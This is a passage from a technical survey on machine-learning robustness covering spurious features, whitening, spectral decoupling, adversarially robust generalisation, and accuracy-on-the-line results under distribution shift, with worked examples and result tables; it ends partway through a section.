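Their theorem uses the four-group model with noise features, except that the spurious feature is multiplied by a scale factor γ. Before this scaling, the core and spurious features have the same variance σ² around their means. The two labels are equally frequent, ρ is the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute, and there are more noise features than examples. As both numbers grow in proportion, the max-margin classifier fitted on whitened data has these weights in the original coordinates:

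core weight → (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious weight → ρσ² / (γ · ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

The spurious weight is inversely proportional to γ, so enlarging the spurious feature no longer increases its effect on the score.

In the simulation, σ was 0.1, γ was 5, and the attribute agreed with the label in 90% of examples, which gives ρ = 0.8. The limiting core weight is then 0.97, and the spurious feature's effect, γ times its weight, is only 0.02. If σ were 1 instead, the two values would be 0.40 and 0.24. Least squares would give the same values with unlimited data. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of scale, but ERM still relies on the spurious feature because it is informative.

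Whitening can also backfire when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, because some noise directions then have almost no variance in the sample and whitening inflates them enormously. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with an estimator that corrects the extreme eigenvalues.

The benchmark experiments used a 50-layer residual network fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, with a probe fitted on the last layer's features. The penalty was chosen using class-balanced validation accuracy, without group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. More recent networks gave similar results.

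Holstege and colleagues argue that whitening helps when the spurious features are the simple ones. In all three networks, a few directions accounted for most of the variance, and the ordinary probe aligned with them. After whitening, the probe relied on directions with much smaller eigenvalues. This happened on MultiNLI too, but worst-group accuracy there hardly changed. They suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that a classifier may need them to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

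One result doesn't fit this explanation well. On Waterbirds, whitening beat standardising by 23.6 points, so standardising did about 10 points worse than leaving the features alone. Standardising also lowered the classifier's simplicity score, though by less than whitening did, so a lower score evidently doesn't guarantee better accuracy on the worst group.

Adding whitening to three existing methods that refit or adjust the last layer gave mixed results. The table shows its effect on worst-group accuracy compared with no preprocessing.

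| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting, which refits on group-balanced data | Improved | Not significant | Not significant |
| Automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to examples the network finds hard | Improved | Not significant | Not significant |
| NeuronTune, which removes coordinates linked to errors | Not significant | Not significant | Fell by 0.8 points |

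Holstege and colleagues argue that whitening had little left to remove because these methods had usually made the classifier less simple already. Whitening improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds the most, and simplicity also fell the most in that case, which supports their explanation.

### Gradient starvation

A strong feature can also prevent a network from learning other features by shrinking the training gradients. With the logistic loss, the gradient from an example with margin m is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has given most examples large margins, very little gradient remains for learning the others. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect.

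"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a linearised network with a weight penalty and two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength. A "feature" here is a principal direction of the network's gradients with respect to its weights, which need not match anything a person would recognise, such as colour or shape.

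Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs. This penalises large margins, so the network is less likely to become very confident on the basis of one feature. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centred data, the basic version of spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening the features and then using an ordinary weight penalty.

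On Coloured MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, slightly above IRM's 67.1% in the same comparison. Spectral decoupling used the pooled training data, without environment labels. The network still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only colour, it classified just 9.4% of test images correctly, the same as ERM. But it was less confident than ERM in these predictions, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

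The settings were tuned on the test environment, as they were for the other methods in that comparison, and this probably matters a great deal. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label in 85% of images and shape in only 75%. A linear model with one number for colour and one for shape would give colour the larger weight whatever the strength of the penalty, and its test accuracy would be 10%. The linear theory therefore does not explain the 68.4% test accuracy. The selected network was right on only 70.0% of its training images, so a user who saw only training conditions would have had little reason to choose it.

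On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The variant used here pulls the outputs towards a separate target for each class and has four settings to tune.

### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues explain the success of the same penalty differently. They consider tasks with a fully informative core feature, such as hair colour in CelebA. A predictor that uses only this feature can give every example the same margin. The max-margin classifier requires only that every margin be at least 1, so it can give some examples very large margins.

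In their linear model, the core feature equals the label y. The spurious feature is B times an attribute that usually agrees with y, and the remaining features are Gaussian noise with variance 1. They prove that if the attribute rarely disagrees with y, and both B and the number of noise features are large enough, the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature. It then correctly classifies at most half of new examples where the attribute and y disagree.

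As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, two of them exceptions, with 298 noise features and B = 10. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, giving a squared norm of 1. A spurious weight of 0.18 gives the other 998 examples a margin of 1.8 before noise. The two exceptions start with margins of −1.8, and memorising them through the noise features adds about 0.05 to the squared norm. Memorising them also disturbs the other margins, but 1.8 is usually enough to keep them all above 1. The total squared norm is about 0.09, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

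The failure does not require an overparameterised model. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, with B = 10 and an attribute that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. When agreement fell to 10% at test, accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

They also prove that, with fewer weights than examples, any classifier with the same margin on every training example uses the core feature alone. Squared loss would find this classifier here because it pulls every output towards its label. This is why unpenalised regression could recover the true weights earlier in this section, while unpenalised logistic regression fails on data that look just as easy.

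Puli and colleagues tested four losses meant to encourage uniform margins in networks by penalising margins that are too large. One falls like the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then rises, and another is spectral decoupling. All four beat ERM on worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The table gives the results for spectral decoupling, with and without group labels in the validation data used for tuning.

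| Method | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| ERM | No | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

These averages come from only two runs each, and ERM's results on CelebA varied a lot. Still, the gains occur on all three datasets and do not depend on group labels. The gain on CelebA is far smaller than the 43 points Pezeshki and colleagues found. Spectral decoupling reached a similar accuracy in both papers, but Puli and colleagues compared it with a much better tuned ERM network.

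It remains unclear why the penalty works. Puli and colleagues point out that an assumption in the gradient starvation theory fails in their linear task, although spectral decoupling works there. Their own argument for uniform margins does not apply to Coloured MNIST, yet the penalty helped there too. A quarter of the labels in that dataset are wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can't give every example the same positive margin.

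## Adversarial perturbations and the amount of data needed

An adversarial perturbation is a different kind of shift, a small change to an input chosen to harm a given classifier the most. It can alter every feature, core or spurious, but each by at most a small amount ε. For photographs, ε is often 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel, a change people seldom notice. Robust accuracy is the share of examples a classifier still gets right after the worst allowed change. In the Gaussian model, high robust accuracy can require far more training data than high ordinary accuracy.

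### The formula for robust accuracy

Take two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, and variance σ² in every coordinate. For a linear classifier with weights w, moving coordinate i by ε in the harmful direction lowers y(w·x) by ε|w_i|, so the worst change lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The remaining steps are the same as for ordinary accuracy and give

robust accuracy(w) = Φ( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

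where ‖w‖₂ is the usual length of w. The best weights follow from the numerator. Each one is proportional to the size of the feature's mean minus ε, and features with means smaller than ε get no weight at all.

In the first section's worked example, with means 1 and 2, an ε of 0.5 lowers the accuracy of ERM from 98.7% to 94.1% and that of the invariant predictor from 84.1% to 69.1%. The spurious feature greatly reduced accuracy when its mean reversed, but here it is the safer of the two features because its mean is larger relative to ε. A classifier that is robust to one of these shifts can therefore be fragile under the other.

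### One example or many

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study this model with d features, a mean vector of length √d, and σ of at most a constant times d^¼. They prove that a single training example is then enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The classifier's weights are yx, the example multiplied by its label, or the average of these vectors when there are n examples.

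The table applies the formula to this classifier when every mean is 1, σ = d^¼/2 and ε = 0.25. The figures are for a typical training sample.

| Features | Robust accuracy from one example | Examples for 99% ordinary accuracy | Examples for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47% | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 0% | 1 | 117 |

With the true means as weights, robust accuracy would be almost 100% in every row, so the problem is entirely in estimating the means. After one example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation σ. This noise largely averages out over the features in the ordinary score. But the adversary's effect on the score grows with the absolute size of every weight, which is mostly noise.

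Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can get an expected robust accuracy noticeably above 50% with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. Given the training data, new positive examples follow a Gaussian around a point z, and new negative examples follow one around −z with the same spread. With little data, z is close to zero in every coordinate. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε in absolute value, an adversary can shift both Gaussians to the same centre, and no classifier can then tell the classes apart. The adversary makes one fixed change per class and doesn't need to know the classifier, so the theorem also covers an ordinary distribution shift in which the class means move.

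Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in networks using adversarial training, which finds a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains on the perturbed image. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, compared with about 87% without an attack.

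### Binary features

Schmidt and colleagues tested how much of this depends on the data being Gaussian by using a second model, in which every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. They set τ to about d^−¼, so that one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy.

In the binary model, as in the Gaussian one, linear classifiers need a number of examples that grows roughly with √d to be robust, and none can withstand an ε above 3τ. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and needs only one example for 99% robust accuracy. Rounding therefore removes the gap between the amounts of data needed for standard and robust accuracy in the binary model.

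This prediction also held for networks. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

The gap can be much wider for other data distributions. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, let the label be an arbitrary function of d − 1 binary features and add one tiny feature whose sign is the label. A classifier that uses only the tiny feature has perfect ordinary accuracy, but an adversary can erase that feature. A robust classifier must therefore learn the arbitrary function, which takes on the order of 2^d examples. A perfectly robust classifier exists in this model, as it does in the binary one. Depending on the distribution,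 robustness can thus require no extra data, a factor of √d more, or exponentially more.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

In these models, enough data always gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which no amount of data is enough. One feature equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and is its opposite otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean ηy. Averaging them gives more than 99% accuracy if η is at least 3/√d. For d = 10,000, η can be as small as 0.03, and an adversary with an ε of 0.06 can then shift every mean from ηy to −ηy.

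The conflict follows from counting. The first feature points to the wrong label in 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so when the first feature disagrees with the Gaussian ones, it must usually follow the Gaussian ones. The attack creates this disagreement in the 95% of examples where the first feature was right. The classifier now gets at most about a fifth of them right, or 19% of all examples. The general bound is

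robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

for a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ. Using the first feature alone gives 95% on both measures.

Tsipras and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none, as the formula for the best weights suggests. Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10 when they removed the 512 directions with the largest variance from the images. Only about 2% of the total variance was left, but an ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. Signals this faint are useful for ordinary classification but easy for an adversary to overwrite. These experiments don't show whether photographs also contain robust features that are just as informative, and the conflict depends on that.

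### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. If any two examples from different classes differ by at least 2r in some coordinate, then assigning every input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than r. They measured this separation in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

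| Dataset | Smallest separation, test to training | Smallest separation within the training set | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These figures all exceed 2ε, though they leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues point out that the model of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this property, because its first feature is noisy and Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere.

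The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. If we drew 50,000 examples from the Tsipras model with 10,000 Gaussian features, even the closest pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, while ε is 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the conflict provably exists in that model. High-dimensional samples are nearly always far apart in this sense, whether or not the underlying classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite dataset don't establish perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

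People can also fail on attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had three people classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. If people would get all the other attacked test images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%. This is a rough estimate because all three people were members of the research team and there were so few of them. Still, it suggests that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a small photograph shows, even if the original was far from every other photograph in the dataset.

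The stronger part of the reply concerns training. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points less accurate under attack on test images than on training images. Dropout narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% without an attack and from 54.4% to 62.4% with one. Since dropout improved both accuracies, the network had not yet reached any unavoidable trade-off between them.

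In practice, robust models still have lower accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### Unlabelled data

If a shortage of data is the problem, unlabelled data may be enough to solve it. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove that it is enough in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Their method, self-training, fits a first classifier to a few labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then averages the newly labelled examples as before. If the first classifier is right two thirds of the time, the wrong labels shrink the average to about a third of θ but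 leave its direction roughly the same, and the noise shrinks as examples are added. Self-training therefore achieves robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary accuracy needs. The number of unlabelled examples it uses is a constant multiple of the number of labelled examples that robust accuracy would otherwise need.

For the test on networks, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected and labelled by hand. They used a classifier to pick out images likely to belong to the ten classes, labelled them with an ordinary network, and then applied a robust training method to the combined set. At an ε of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% with the same method and no extra images to 62.5%. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training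 without the robust method gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy but 0% under attack, so extra data alone did not make a network robust.

SVHN allows a cleaner test because its 531,000 additional images come with labels, which Carmon and colleagues could remove. The attack on SVHN had an ε of 4/255.

| Training data | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% | 94.7% |
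| The same, plus 531,000 without labels | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| All 604,000 with labels | 86.4% | 97.5% |

The true labels added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, very close to what the theorem suggests. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled images.

### Generated images and the present record

Later work replaced the collected images with ones from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

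| Generated images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 layers | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 28 layers | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 28 layers | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 70 layers, wider | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The rows also differ in training time, so the images do not account for all of the improvement. But the two accuracies rise together, which is further evidence that the networks of 2018 were far from any inherent trade-off between them.

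The Gaussian model doesn't explain this success. The diffusion model learned only from the same 50,000 training images. The equivalent in the Gaussian model would be to fit a Gaussian to the training data, draw new examples from it and average them, which only recovers the original estimate of the mean. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem covers every algorithm, including one that generates its own data. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly, but the 50,000 images evidently contained much more usable information than their training method extracted. This also makes Carmon and colleagues' result harder to interpret. A million generated images helped a network of the same design about as much as 500,000 real ones, so the gain from the real images may not have come mainly from new information.

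Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% with a larger network and 300 million different generated images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised this to 75.28% without more data. It replaced the trained network's internal signals with their average when they were close to it, which blocks many small perturbations. In July 2026 this was still the highest figure for CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison. The same network is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

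### Direction and rate

As the Gaussian model predicts, deep networks need more data for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, and most of that data can be unlabelled. But robust accuracy rises much more gradually with photographs than in the Gaussian example with a million features, where it climbs from 42% with 10 training examples to 99% with 15. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness on subsets of CIFAR-10, and each doubling of the data added only about 5 points. (They limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.) In the table of generated images, the two 28-layer networks differ by a factor of 20 in data and 3.3 points in robust accuracy, or less than one point per doubling.

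Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the robust accuracy of many training runs with different network sizes, amounts of data and image quality. The curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality, whereas robust accuracy in the Gaussian example approaches 100%. They estimate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

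## Predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy in training conditions

For many shifts that no adversary chose, such as a new camera or a second hospital, a model's accuracy before the shift predicts its accuracy afterwards very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the two accuracies of many models against each other and found that the points often lie close to a straight line. The Gaussian model gives such a line if a shift rescales all the features alike. If a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, models that were more accurate before the shift can be less accurate after it, so these plots are some evidence of which kind of shift occurs naturally.

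### The line and its exceptions

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one. They plotted both accuracies on the probit scale, which applies the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, so an accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

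| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection process | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects (YCB-Objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
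| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 (FMoW) | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam), pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests follow the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the regularisation or using between 1% and 80% of the training data moved models along the line but not off it. (The fits look good partly because the models differ so much in accuracy, which raises R².)

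The clearest exception was Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and are tested on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy before the shift ranged from about 50% to 95% after it, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The linear fit was also poor for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, and for the wildlife photographs when the training distribution was split differently.

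### Deriving the line

Suppose two Gaussian classes have means yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier w has accuracy Φ(t), where t = w·μ/(σ‖w‖). If a shift multiplies the means by α and the standard deviation by γ, the accuracy becomes Φ(αt/γ). The factor α/γ does not depend on w, so on the probit scale every linear classifier lies on one line through zero with slope α/γ. For a slope of 0.64:

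| Accuracy before the shift | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the shift | 70.5% | 79.4% | 85.4% | 93.2% |

An increase in accuracy from 95% to 99% in training conditions corresponds to an increase of 7.8 points under the shift. The same relation would therefore be a curve on an ordinary scale.

Miller and colleagues also let the mean move by a distance β in a random direction. In d dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. With probability 1 − δ, the move changes a classifier's position on the probit scale by at most

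(β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

With 10,000 features, β = γσ and δ = 5%, this is 0.027, or about one percentage point at most.

Most of the shifts in the earlier sections violate the condition that the weights are independent of the shift's direction. ERM puts weight on spurious features, and a reversal moves the mean along those same features. In the two-feature example from the first section, the classifier with higher training accuracy has lower test accuracy.

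The derivation also covers only two classes. A ten-class model that guesses at random scores 10% on both test sets, whereas a line through zero with slope 0.64 would give it 20.6% after the shift. A line for CIFAR-10 therefore needs an intercept, which the theorem does not supply. The theorem explains the shape of the plot, but it does not predict the slope for real images unless somebody can measure α and γ without using the accuracies.

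### Covariance, and a test with noise

If the features have covariance Σ before the shift and Σ′ after it, the factor α/γ becomes

α · √(wᵀΣw / wᵀΣ′w)

This is the same for every classifier only if Σ′ is a multiple of Σ. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 84.1% accurate. Adding noise of variance 1 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 76.0% and the second's to 54.0%. If the added noise instead has the same covariance as the data, both accuracies fall to 76.0%.

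How much accuracy a classifier keeps under equal noise in all directions depends on wᵀΣw/wᵀw, which Holstege and colleagues use to measure simplicity. The preference for large-variance features therefore protects accuracy here, although it does harm when those features are spurious. Miller and colleagues found that ridge regularisation improves robustness in this setting.

Miller and colleagues tested the covariance condition on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise to the test images. With equal, independent noise in every pixel, R² was 0.44. With noise of similar magnitude but the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93 for the same models. This is better evidence for the Gaussian model than the linear trends alone, because the theory correctly predicted that matching the covariance would improve the fit. But the shift was artificial, and they acknowledge that their theory does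 not explain why fog gives a precise line and ordinary noise does not.

### A line for models that training produces

The argument so far takes the classifiers as given. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) derives a linear relationship between performance in training conditions and performance under shift for trained models. The shift changes the covariance of Gaussian inputs but not the rule that produces the labels.

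In linear regression with more examples than features, the shift multiplies the test error by the average ratio of new to old variance across directions. Suppose half the directions have variance 1.5 in training and half have 0.5. If the shift swaps them, the factor is (0.33 + 3)/2 = 1.67, however many examples there are. If it instead raises 1.5 to 1.8 and lowers 0.5 to 0.2, the factor is 0.8 and the error falls. The swap is a hard shift because it moves variance into directions that the training data contained little information about.

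As the number of random features varies in random features regression, the model Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, the error after the shift equals a constant plus a slope times the error before it. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. The proof assumes that data and model size grow together without limit, that there is no ridge penalty, and that there are more random features than training examples. With fewer features than examples, the relation is clearly curved.

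Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this prediction with published ImageNet results. The slope was 1.37 for greyscale images, which are harder, and 0.95 for images on which human annotators strongly agreed. Both slopes fall on the side of 1 that the theory predicts, but the theory relates squared errors, while these slopes relate accuracies. The theory also implies that larger models lose less accuracy under a shift. That doesn't contradict the worst-group results on model size, because the theory assumes that no feature's relation to the label changes.

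### Agreement between pairs of models

Fitting the accuracy line requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, which is often unavailable. Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction, needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement after a shift is also linear in agreement before it, apparently only for neural networks. Where the accuracy and agreement lines match, unlabelled data from the shifted distribution are enough to estimate accuracy there.

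*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) shows that linear classifiers on Gaussian classes also have the agreement line. The result requires an extra assumption about how the models differ, because accuracy does not determine agreement. Two binary classifiers with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on all inputs if they always err together. The paper approximates a classifier trained by gradient descent from a random start as a mixture of a random vector and the best possible classifier.

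Two random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the angle between two such classifiers depends only on how far each has moved towards the best classifier. Rescaling the features leaves the angle unchanged and multiplies both values of t by the same factor. For pairs at the same stage of training, agreement before the shift therefore determines agreement after it.

Baek and colleagues also prove that the scatter around the agreement line grows with the scatter around the accuracy line. If the agreement line fits poorly on unlabelled data, that is a sign that the accuracy line may also fit poorly. Their experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images support the theory.

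With two classes, if two classifiers both flip every prediction, they agree exactly as often as before, so agreement cannot be used to detect this failure. A pair with 9.0% accuracy after a spurious feature reverses can have the same agreement as a pair with 91.0% accuracy.

### When more accurate models do worse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained the last layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes tended to go with higher accuracy before the shift and lower accuracy after it, although the differences were small.

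They then trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty that pushes the layers to use different features. The results covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed the falling trend clearly. Accuracy in the new hospital improved up to a point and then declined.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only models trained for ten passes, the falling lines merged into a vertical one, the pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had reported in a large comparison. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to differing extents, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, using accuracy in training conditions to choose when to stop training reduced accuracy under shift.

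They give the familiar explanation, proving for linear regression that adding a spurious feature lowers the loss in training conditions and raises it under a large enough shift. They do not know how common such cases are, and many of the models that show the pattern most clearly on Camelyon17 came from a method designed to produce unusual models.

Noisy labels can also make accuracy under shift fall as accuracy in training conditions rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on Coloured MNIST until they fitted every training label. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label.

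| Training labels | Fits every training label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Half at risk of corruption | Yes | Negative |
| Half at risk of corruption | No | Positive but weaker |

The problem comes from memorising, as with the exceptions in the section on model size. The spurious correlation alone was not enough to cause it, since the clean data contained that correlation too. A linear classifier that fits wrong labels has to put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, so a shift in those features changes its predictions. In a simulation, adding more data with noisy labels raised accuracy before the shift but lowered accuracy after it, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

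The theorem behind this gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose a classifier has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features, and the shift moves each feature in the harmful direction by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then falls by 2 on average. The classifier will misclassify an example that scored 1 before the shift with probability 97.7%, and the theorem's lower bound is 86%.

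Memorising noise makes a model vulnerable, but to do harm the shift must also line up with the weights in the harmful direction. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights, and that a slight departure from perpendicular is enough to do harm. But if each of the 100 features were equally likely to move either way, the average movements would mostly cancel. They would typically change the score by only about 0.2, and most examples with a score of 1 would still be classified correctly. The same cancellation produces the line in Miller and colleagues' theorem.

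### Do benchmarks with the line test spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, take the line as evidence that a benchmark cannot test whether a method avoids harmful spurious features. If using every correlation in the training data also helps after the shift, the benchmark contains no such features. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to noise.

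Most of the datasets they audited still show the line. This offers another reason why IRM and its relatives do not beat ERM in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, since what ERM learned may not lower its accuracy on the test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such a benchmark would miss. A model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to detect the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, and such a model can miss the condition in untreated patients.

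The argument is persuasive for benchmarks on which a wide variety of models follow the line, but weaker if the models all rely on the spurious feature to a similar degree. We can extend the two-feature example by giving every classifier a weight of 1 on the core feature, k on the spurious one, and random weights on many useless features. The random weights divide a classifier's two accuracies, on the probit scale, by the same number, so classifiers with the same k lie on a line even if the spurious feature reverses completely. With complete reversal, the line's slope is (1 − 2k)/(1 + 2k), which is −0.6 for ERM's k of 2 but +0.33 for a k of 0.25. The line can therefore slope upward even when the reversal is harmful. Detecting the reversal requires comparing models with different values of k, which is close to what Teney and colleagues achieved with their penalty.

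A line fitted to accuracy on the whole test set can also hide failures on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They searched each shifted test set for examples on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions did worse, then measured the correlation between the two accuracies on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

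| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
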